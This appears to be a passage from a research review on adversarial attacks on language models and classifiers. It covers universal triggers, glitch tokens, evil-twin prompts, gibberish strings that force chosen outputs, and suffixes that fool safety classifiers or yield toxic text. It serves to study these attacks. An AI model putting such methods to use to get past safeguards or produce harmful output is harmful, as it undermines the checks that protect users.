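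These figures suggest that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on features that synonyms can break, but only if the swaps preserve the label. In many published attacks, they often don't. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two well-known attacks had preserved the meaning of a text. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree", and one swap had changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". When they tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also found that a large fraction of substitutions in four widely used methods were invalid. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged that the sentiment stayed the same after a swap in 85% of original sentences, but in only 71% of the sentences that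 the paper's search had constructed.

Many attacks choose substitute words by distance between word embeddings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, point out that "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. A classifier may be right to change its answer when an attack swaps one for the other.

Character edits are easier to justify because readers can usually work out the intended word. A small edit can still change the model's input substantially, since a misspelled word often splits into different tokens.

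Deleting words preserves a text's correct label only up to a point. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that removes unimportant words one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained, and the model was as confident as before, but people were less accurate on the shortened text. It is doubtful that such short fragments have a correct label.

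Universal triggers and adversarial suffixes insert tokens into a text. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Text-CRS* that word insertion and deletion have no counterpart among the image transformations that earlier work had studied, such as rotation and scaling. Inserting a few irrelevant tokens leaves every original word in place, and a favourable review with gibberish in front of it is still favourable. But the length of the insertion must be limited, because an attacker could otherwise insert an entire second review.

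### Two senses of fragile

A non-robust feature is fragile in the sense that permitted edits to ordinary inputs break its link with the label. A string can also be called fragile if it stops working when someone edits it, for instance by replacing one of its ten tokens, but this kind of fragility does not meet the definition.

A fragile string doesn't imply a fragile feature, or the reverse. If putting "awful" in front of a favourable review fools a classifier, "dreadful" will probably work too, so the string isn't fragile. But the feature "contains the word awful" is fragile, because anyone can add that word to a favourable review. A string that fails when one token changes may depend on a coincidence in one model's weights rather than on any feature of the data.

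Crawford and colleagues found that randomly cropping and recolouring images mostly undid the attacks that did not transfer between models and left the ordinary ones working. If the same holds for text, a suffix that stops working after a few character changes is more likely to exploit a quirk of one model than a non-robust feature.

### A worked example

Suppose a token occurs in 12% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and that half of all reviews are positive. Let f = +1 if a review contains the token and −1 if it does not. The average of f is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76 over positive reviews and 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 over negative ones. With y = +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the usefulness is

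E[ y · f ] = ½ × (−0.76) − ½ × (−0.96) = 0.10

If the attacker may delete the token, f becomes −1 for every positive review. Negative reviews stay as they are, because deletion cannot add a token. The worst-case value is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.96 = −0.02. If the attacker may also insert the token, f always has the wrong sign and the value is −1.

More generally, if a token occurs in a share p of positive reviews and q of negative ones, its usefulness is p − q. Its worst-case usefulness is −q under deletion, p − 1 under insertion and −1 under both. The table compares the token with the word "excellent", using invented rates of p = 20% and q = 5% for the word.

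| Permitted edits | Token (12% and 2%) | "excellent" (20% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Deletion | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Insertion | −0.88 | −0.80 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

(Scaling the feature to a variance of 1, as in the formal definition, would divide the token's values by about 0.51 but would not change any signs.)

"Excellent" fails every test that the token fails. The edits are usually fair because they don't change the review's sentiment. A long, enthusiastic review is still positive without the word, and a negative review is still negative if it mentions the cinema's excellent seats. Exceptions, such as a review that consists only of "Excellent", are too rare to make the feature robust. If insertion is permitted, a token's presence is a non-robust feature unless the token appears in every positive review.

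If an attacker can only swap synonyms, a meaningless token can count as robust and a meaningful word as non-robust, which is the opposite of what one would want. Replacing "excellent" with "superb" breaks a feature that detects "excellent", but a stray formatting fragment has no synonyms, so the feature that detects it keeps its full usefulness of 0.10. A feature that detects any word of praise would survive synonym swaps, but would still fail if the attacker could insert words.

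So showing that a feature of text is non-robust does not show that it is alien to people. That conclusion requires the other half of the fourth premise, about what people can see as relevant.

### The objection that every single-word correlation is spurious

Some researchers would count even "excellent" as a non-robust feature. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. A fluent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and does not judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

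They turn the idea into a statistical test. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with a particular label, and the share expected without any correlation is p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

In a sample of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, the token from the worked example would appear in 60 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. That makes p̂ about 0.86 and z about 6.0. The threshold for significance is about 5 after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, the number in one of the datasets examined. In a sample of 100 reviews with the same proportions, z would be only 1.9. The test can therefore detect a weak correlation for a common word but may miss a strong one for a rare token.

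Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and found many correlated words. The words most strongly associated with "neutral" were "for" and "to", while "there" and "near" ranked high for "entailment". They then gave a trained model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences. Still, this is decent evidence that text classifiers pick up predictive patterns people would not think to look for, and these patterns consist of ordinary words.

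The objection matters less for whether a feature is useful. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" helps a system classify real reviews, and usefulness requires only that. They object that relying on the word is not the same as understanding language. But if every single-word correlation is spurious, calling a correlation spurious doesn't distinguish "excellent" from the meaningless token either.

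*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a word correlates with the label from whether the label depends on the word. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if the reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label can also depend on words that don't predict it individually. If writers negated exactly half of their positive and half of their negative statements, neither the adjective nor the negation alone would predict the label, yet changing either one would flip it. Eisenstein argues that deciding whether the label depends on a word takes knowledge of the task.

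*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) measures this dependence with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label changes when a feature is replaced by something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature gives a text a label it didn't have before. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in an inference task can score high on necessity, but it is rarely sufficient.

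These measures describe how the correct label responds to an edit, while robustness concerns how the feature responds to edits that leave the correct label unchanged. In the worked example, replacing "excellent" with "mediocre" will change the correct label of some reviews, while replacing a formatting fragment will change almost none. A good candidate for an alien feature in text would therefore predict the label in the data, have low necessity and low sufficiency, and mean nothing to people shown it alongside the task. Joshi and colleagues artificially built something close to this by adding "!!" to a quarter of their inference examples, 90% of which had the label "neutral". But people can easily name that pattern once they know to look for it.

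### Rival explanations

A string can change a model's output without satisfying all four premises.

A token string may exploit a readable shortcut, a predictive pattern that people can see and name. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of negation words, which correlate with contradiction in inference data written by crowdworkers but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A shortcut can meet every criterion for a non-robust feature except being invisible to people. If people can guess the string's effect from its words, or if hand-picked words with similar meanings work about as well, that would be evidence of a shortcut. Measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut is harder. Joshi and colleagues tested a small language model on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the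 second. Its accuracy was 12.9% on one test set and 82.5% on another, probably in part because the first set also required grammar that the training data rarely contained.

A second possibility is that a garbled string still contains ordinary meaning, which the model recovers. According to *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), language models process unreadable rewrites of instructions by filtering out irrelevant tokens and inferring the meaning from the rest. Despite the paper's title, this content is not a non-robust feature, because people can also understand it once they find it. If this explanation is right, a clear paraphrase of the string should have the same effect, and removing the few content words should weaken that effect far more than removing the filler.

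The string may instead trigger a model artefact, a response that comes from one model's weights or tokenizer and doesn't reflect any predictive pattern in the data. Retraining the model on the same data from different random starting weights should usually remove an artefact in the weights, and other models should learn nothing useful from the string.

Finally, a suffix may override the rest of the prompt, so that the model's reply depends mostly on the suffix. Measurements inside the model could support this, for example if blocking the flow of information from the suffix restored the usual refusal. But an override describes how the suffix acts without explaining why those tokens have so much influence. The cause could still be a learned feature or an artefact, so this explanation only partly competes with the others.

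### Under-trained tokens

The clearest artefacts come from the vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from a smaller and different collection of text than the model's training data. Some tokens therefore enter the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training, so the model never learns a sensible embedding for them. Researchers call these glitch tokens, or under-trained tokens. A model given one as input may hallucinate, produce garbled text or fail to repeat the token.

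Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect under-trained tokens from a model's weights. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input embeddings of unused tokens towards zero, so an unusually short embedding suggests that a token is under-trained. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this standard. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the weight-based indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training.

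The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and they confirmed 178 of 993. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the dataset mismatch being the main cause. In another model, Land and Bartolo traced several tokens to a single file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect.

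A token absent from every training review has p = q = 0, so its usefulness is 0 and it does not satisfy the first two premises. Any strong effect it has on the model must come from the model's failure to learn the token. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier work in which glitch tokens noticeably shifted a model's attention patterns and the values in its intermediate layers.

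This kind of artefact can also transfer between models. Land and Bartolo used open models to predict which tokens would cause trouble in closed OpenAI models with the same tokenizer, and all the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. A string that works on two models may therefore provide no evidence about the data if the models share a tokenizer and the same gaps in training.

Gradient search can also find under-trained tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, a method that looks for the tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, without assuming anything about their embeddings. A search for adversarial strings has a different goal but could find the same tokens by accident. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that changes how the tokenizer splits the text around these tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.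 A simpler way to test whether under-trained tokens explain why adversarial strings work is to exclude them from the search. If the search still finds strings that work, those tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

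## Universal triggers in text classifiers

Text classifiers are the easiest place to test the four premises. Their training sets are often public and use only two or three labels, so a researcher can take a word that fools a classifier and count how often it occurs with each label.

### One word in front of a sentence

Wallace and colleagues got their strongest result on SNLI, a collection of inference pairs in which the first sentence is a photo caption and the second is called the hypothesis. They used two classifiers to search for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. They used a third, with the same architecture as one of these two but different word embeddings, only to test whether the words transferred. The table gives accuracy on entailment pairs for three of the words.

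| Word added | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "sad" | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

The paper's headline figure is a fall from 89.94% to 0.55%, which matches the average over the three classifiers for "championship".

Each word pushes the classifier towards a particular label. With "nobody" in front, the second classifier labelled 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions, and with "sad" it labelled 94.19% of those pairs as neutral. Contradiction pairs were much harder to flip, with the five most effective words lowering accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

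The held-out classifier failed as badly as the other two, as expected if the words exploit something in the data. But all three classifiers were trained on SNLI, so this result can't show whether the words would cause errors in a classifier trained on different data.

### Words that give the label away

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that SNLI hypotheses often reveal their labels. For each photo caption, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, and they took shortcuts. To write something false, many added a negation or said that the people in the photo were asleep. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". A simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always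 guessing the most common label.

To find the telltale words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log[ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

If the word and the label are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Suppose there are 9,000 hypotheses, 3,000 for each label, and a word occurs in 90 of them: 81 contradictions, 6 neutral and 3 entailed. Then p(word, contradiction) is 0.009, p(word) is 0.01 and p(contradiction) is 1/3. The ratio is 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99.

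A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, so it ranks above the common word on much weaker evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word–label count before computing PMI. In the example, this lowers the common word's score to about 0.33 and the rare word's to about 0.01.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI this way and looked up their triggers. The ten they list for contradiction were all above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" at the top. Eight of the ten for neutral were above the 98th. The triggers for entailment varied more, with five above the 95th percentile and the rest between the 22nd and the 85th. Triggers were also least successful at producing entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that classifiers predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the caption, and a fixed trigger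 can't match the words in every caption.

Wallace and colleagues also used words with high PMI as triggers, without any search. On entailment pairs, "no" cut the second classifier's accuracy to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. This is the best evidence for the third premise, that the model responds because of the pattern in the data. The words came from counts in the dataset, so quirks in the classifier's weights could not have influenced the choice. They did not run the more direct test of retraining the classifier without the correlation.

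More data of the same kind is unlikely to remove the correlations. Gardner and colleagues model the crowdworkers' habits as a filter. Suppose a word has no real connection with either of two labels, but writers discard a share r of the examples that pair it with one label and write new ones instead. The other label's share among examples with that word then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writers makes the estimate of that share more precise but doesn't change the share itself.

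*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models had written the hypotheses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the main signs of contradiction for a model that sees only SNLI hypotheses.

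### A rare word with a large effect

Gururangan and colleagues report that "nobody" occurs in only 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions. In a balanced set of contradictions and entailments, its usefulness p − q would therefore be at most 0.001, or about 0.02 after scaling to a variance of 1. The word is barely useful by the definition used for images.

Almost every hypothesis that contains "nobody" is a contradiction. By responding strongly to the word, a classifier can lower its loss on the few examples that contain it, with almost no increase in loss on the rest. Usefulness is an average over all inputs, most of which lack the word, so it poorly predicts how strongly a classifier will respond when an attacker adds the word to every input.

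Ranking by PMI misses common words such as "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues found that these words' slight correlations with a label shift a model's confidence, but the words are too weak to work as universal triggers.

### When the trigger changes the correct label

"Nobody" is also an awkward example because it is a negation. "Nobody a man is dancing" is ungrammatical, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean that no man is dancing. The classifier's new answer might then be right, and the edit would not be a permitted change.

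Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied universal triggers in fact-checking classifiers, which decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. They searched for one-word triggers in the usual way, then repeated the search with an extra term favoring words that a second model scored as preserving the claim's meaning.

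Negations made up 8 of the 18 best triggers from the ordinary search (the top three for each of the six ways to turn one label into another). Triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" lowered the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) from 0.938 to 0.060 on average. With the extra term, only 1 of the 18 best triggers was a negation, and that average fell only to 0.702.

So most of the damage in that direction probably came from words that reverse a claim. Some damage remained, but the second model's judgement is only a proxy for a person's, and some of the remaining triggers may have changed the correct label. The objection is weaker for words like "championship" and "tv" because they don't negate anything, though they can add information that isn't in the caption. The SNLI results are therefore better evidence that classifiers use these words than that they use them wrongly.

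### Reading comprehension

SQuAD is a set of questions about paragraphs, where each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question. They put it in front of every paragraph, surrounded by words they had found by search, and counted how often the model returned exactly that answer.

According to the paper's abstract, 72% of "why" questions received a violent phrase as the answer. That figure is for a shortened version of the trigger, tested on a model that wasn't used in the search. The full trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time on the model used in the search and 49.7% of the time on the other model. Deleting any word weakened the trigger on the original model, but deleting certain words strengthened it on the other. Part of the trigger therefore seems to be specific to the original model.

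Wallace and colleagues tested whether associations in the data explain these triggers by computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each question type and the four tokens on either side of the correct answer. Some trigger words fit, such as "because" in the trigger for "why" questions, which is the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to such a question. Others do not, such as "how" in the trigger for "who" questions, which never occurs within four tokens before the answer to a "who" question.

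They then built 20 triggers for each question type by drawing at random from the most strongly associated words. The table compares the best of these with the false answer alone and with a searched trigger, all on the same model.

| Question type | False answer alone | Best trigger from associated words | Searched trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
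| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

Only "who" shows much benefit from the associated words. Word order may be part of the reason, since shuffling the searched words of the "why" trigger cut its success from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%.

Another experiment suggests a better explanation for the triggers' success than individual words. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96.0% of the time for "why". The model had apparently learned to look for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, in suitable surroundings, and paid little attention to the rest of the question. This shortcut is easy to understand once described, but counting individual words would not reveal it.

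### Triggers made from the training data

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a classifier that detects unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service can be made to label them as fair. The researchers trained the classifier on part of a collection of clauses from 100 contracts. Legal experts had labelled about nine in ten of the clauses as fair.

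They compared triggers found by search with words chosen only by their association with the label "fair", which requires access to the training data but not to the classifier. Besides PMI, they used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by p(word, label) and so favours common words. In the earlier example, LMI is 0.0089 for the word that occurs 90 times and 0.0001 for the word that occurs once.

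| Eight words or tokens added | Share of unfair clauses detected |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| Highest PMI | About 76% |
| Highest LMI | About 60% |
| Searched, whole words only | 13.9% to 22.6% |
| Searched, any token | 12.8% to 19.2% |

(The ranges cover three positions in the clause. The paper gives the starting figure both as accuracy and as an F1 score, so the exact size of each fall is uncertain.)

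The PMI list contained rare words such as "berlin" and "android", while the LMI list had ordinary contract words such as "information" and "payment". LMI probably worked better because a classifier can learn little from a word it has seen only a few times. But the LMI words lowered detection by only about 20 percentage points, while the searched triggers lowered it by 58 to 67.

Leaving word fragments and special tokens out of the search weakened the triggers only slightly, so strange tokens do not explain the difference. The triggers it found included many courtroom words about witnesses and testimony, which seem out of place in terms of service. The classifier started from a language model trained on legal text, so it may have kept associations with these words from that training, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

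### Triggers made from the model alone

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, worked without any training data. They first searched for texts that made a classifier as confident as possible in one label, which they call class impressions. They then searched for triggers that changed the classifier's answer on these artificial texts, and tested the triggers on real ones. On positive film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same as with a search that used real reviews. (Although they had banned a list of sentiment words, the trigger contained "useless" twice, so this fall is not very surprising.)

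The words in the class impressions tended to have low entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the word is known:

H = −Σ p(label | word) log₂ p(label | word)

The label entropy is 0.56 bits for the word that occurs in 81 contradictions, 6 neutral hypotheses and 3 entailed ones, compared with 1.58 bits for a word spread evenly over the three labels. The search found words that predict the label in the data, even though it had access only to the classifier. This supports the first two premises.

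The match was loose, however. Nearly all the examples that Singla and colleagues list are above the 98th percentile for PMI, but the averages over all class-impression words were between 68 and 82, compared with an expected average of about 50 for random words. The words also varied in strength as triggers. Some cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% when placed in front of real SNLI hypotheses, while others cut it only from 79% to about 70%. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which labels had the stronger words.

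### The words left after deletion

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* uses input reduction, which deletes words from an input while keeping the classifier's answer the same. SNLI hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average. In one example, a caption describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is about two men dancing there. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the classifier still answered "contradiction" with 71% confidence.

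People's accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the pairs were shortened, and they found the remaining words about as sensible as words left by random deletion. But another classifier gave the same answer on the shortened pairs 81.3% of the time.

That agreement suggests both classifiers had learned the same cues from SNLI. But the researchers' main explanation is overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to fragments. When they trained the classifier further to give less confident predictions on shortened inputs, its accuracy on normal pairs stayed the same and the fragments left after shortening grew to an average of 2.2 words. The two explanations are compatible, since dataset cues could determine which label a fragment receives and overconfidence could explain why the classifier assigns that label with such high confidence.

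### Triggers that remain meaningless

Researchers have done the least analysis on the triggers that look most like evidence of alien features. Wallace and colleagues found three-word sentiment triggers with no obvious connection to praise or blame, one of which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also attacked a character-level sentiment classifier, where a four-character string containing punctuation cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. The string is unlikely to occur in film reviews, so a model artefact seems more plausible than a predictive pattern. But they ran the PMI analysis only on SNLI and SQuAD, so it remains unclear which explanation is right for either sentiment classifier.

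"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" contrasts triggers that people can interpret, such as "because" for "why" questions, with a trigger for GPT-2, an early text generator, that it describes as nonsensical. The GPT-2 trigger made the model produce racist text and also worked on a larger version of GPT-2.

The GPT-2 trigger has some meaning, since its last word names an ethnic group. That word alone rarely produced explicit racism, but the trigger still worked when another group's name replaced it. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, put 100 random English words in its place, and only 5 led to problematic output. They propose that the trigger approximates the meaning of the text it was optimised to produce, and they found that the model's final-layer representations of the two are close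 together. This closeness is weak evidence for their proposal, because the model prepares its next token in the final layer, so a string that leads to racist text could have a representation close to that of such text whatever the mechanism.

### The gap between associated words and searched triggers

For SNLI, the evidence for the first three premises is good. The trigger words occur in the data, predict the label there, and work even when a researcher picks them by counting. The account fails on the fourth premise. These features are shortcuts that break easily when a word is added, but people can read them and, in cases like "nobody" and "because", see why they matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper, likewise finds that strings found by search fool safety classifiers through non-robust shortcuts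 that can take a readable form.

Counting explains much less of the effect on SQuAD and contract clauses. Some of the gap may come from an unfair comparison, because a search keeps the best of many candidates, whereas Xu and colleagues tested one word list per measure. Some may come from combinations and word order, which PMI ignores, or from associations learned before the classifier saw the task's data. Some could be artefacts of individual models, as the SQuAD words that helped on only one model suggest. Invisible predictive features could also contribute, but none of these studies has isolated one.

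## Unreadable prompts that do the work of readable ones

A universal trigger only has to push a classifier towards one of a few labels, and a crude association can be enough to do this. A request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil" carries much more information, yet researchers have found unreadable strings that get nearly the same replies from a language model as such requests do. Either the model responds to patterns that people cannot see, or the string still contains the request and people fail to pick it out.

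### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that could replace ordinary prompts, and named them evil twins. To measure how well a string p replaces a natural prompt p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to its possible replies:

d(p* ‖ p) = average over replies r of [ log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p) ]

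The average is over the model's replies to p*. The divergence is 0 if every reply has the same probability under both prompts, and it grows as the replies to p* become less likely under p. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each natural prompt. The first logarithm does not depend on p, so the search only has to find the string p that makes those 100 replies most probable. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method used to find most adversarial suffixes.

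For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. One of the original prompts asked for a description of how stars form. GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the evil twin. If the divergence uses natural logarithms and the reply is 100 tokens long, the average token would be about 15% less probable under GPT-4's question than under the original prompt, but only about 4% less probable under the evil twin.

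The full comparison covered 100 prompts for Vicuna, an open chat model. In 92% of cases, searching from GPT-4's guess produced a twin closer to the original than the guess itself. That figure fell to 54% when the search started from arbitrary tokens.

This does not mean that gibberish conveys a request better than English. The divergence depends on the exact wording of the replies, and prompts that use "Describe" and "What leads to" tend to produce different wordings of the same facts. GPT-4 also had to guess without Vicuna's probabilities, which the search used at every step.

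The twins are also partly readable. All five examples that open the paper contain content words from the original request. GPT-4's guess for the request about soil was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out how many ways the user wanted. The twin contains "aerate soil" and "két ways". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the search recovered the number from the replies.

The twins work about as well without the odd characters. Melamed and colleagues showed this by repeating the search with only the tokens that appeared in a collection of English text, which excluded about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000. Adding a penalty for improbable text made the twins more fluent and somewhat less accurate, but they still beat GPT-4's guess in 81% of cases.

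Twins made for Vicuna also worked on other companies' models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 71 of 100 replies from Vicuna, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro and 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Readable words in the twins, such as "aerate soil", would explain this better than a quirk of Vicuna's weights.

Melamed and colleagues concluded that even the garbled tokens in the twins play an important role. They replaced single tokens with a marker that stands for an unknown token, and this generally changed the model's behaviour more in the twins than in the natural prompts. If only a few related words in a twin mattered, most replacements would have had no effect.

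### Filler, keywords and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked more closely at what each token does. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, continue passages from Wikipedia. They then searched for ten-token strings that made the model write exactly the same continuations, which averaged about eight tokens. This gave them 208 strings to analyze.

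First they deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or similar, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. The search has to fill a fixed number of slots, so some tokens are probably just filler.

The last token could almost never be removed, and it is often the easiest to understand. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair made of a string's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text. For example, one string ends in "they", and the continuation begins with "attack". Because the model predicts one token after another, a last token that leads naturally into the continuation helps the model begin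 it.

Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The number of such replacements varied widely, and they use it to distinguish fillers from keywords. Fillers can be replaced by many unrelated tokens but can't be removed without changing the continuation. Keywords can be replaced by only a few tokens, usually ones with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

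Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiment. On average, about 303 of the 10,000 replacements tried for a token (3%) were harmless, so a replacement picked at random would usually change the continuation. This could happen even if the token carried no meaning that people would miss. Melamed and colleagues also tried only one replacement, which was unusual.

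The effect of these strings also depends on the order of their tokens. When Rakotonirina and colleagues left the last token in place and shuffled the others, the new continuations barely overlapped with the old ones, scoring 0.06 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. This may be partly because shuffling separates the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split.

Natural prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the short continuation. The last token mattered most, and shuffling the tokens was as destructive as it was for the unreadable prompts. This suggests that the prompts found by the search rely on the way the model handles all text, rather than on a separate mechanism for gibberish.

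The four researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter, by reading each string together with its continuation and marking the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the rest. This is evidence that people can identify the important tokens, but the annotators were experts who already knew what the model had written. Someone who sees only the string would find the task harder.

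### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

A harder task is to make a chat model write a specific sentence chosen in advance. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) took 200 sentences or titles from each of several sources and searched for 20-token strings that would make a model produce each one. They counted a string as successful only if the model's reply contained the exact text.

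| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Company emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

(Toxic sentences were easier to produce than any of these, even though the developers had trained the models to avoid them.)

The search succeeded much more often when the target text was already likely under the model. It worked more often on Wikipedia text, which is fairly predictable, than on emails. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna model, but for targets of more than 22 tokens it succeeded less than 20% of the time. For random sequences of tokens, the rate was below 3%. So the strings seem to steer the model towards text it could plausibly have produced without them.

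On average, only about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and strings with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. This is evidence against the strings simply spelling out the answer. But counting shared tokens misses related words, fragments and translations. One string was meant to produce a sentence about *Moskva*, the second and final studio album by a Russian pop group. It contained "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio" and a German word for "second". The model called *Moskva* the second and final studio album by a Russian post-hardcore band, so the attempt counted as a failure although most of the content matched the target.

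Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", although neither appeared in any target. Strings for news titles sometimes contained "news" or "title". This looks like a predictive pattern from the training data, since encyclopaedic sentences are much more likely to follow the word "Wikipedia" than to follow other words. If so, the pattern meets the first two premises of the non-robust feature account, but these words are readable. Cherepanova and Zou did not count how often the pattern occurs in the training data or test these tokens separately, so we don't know how much they contribute to the effect.

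The strings were fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful strings (the paper's introduction says above 80%), and changing two or more broke over 90%. Moving four tokens broke over 95%. Removing all the punctuation broke 97%, probably in part because the strings contain so much punctuation that this often changes several tokens at once.

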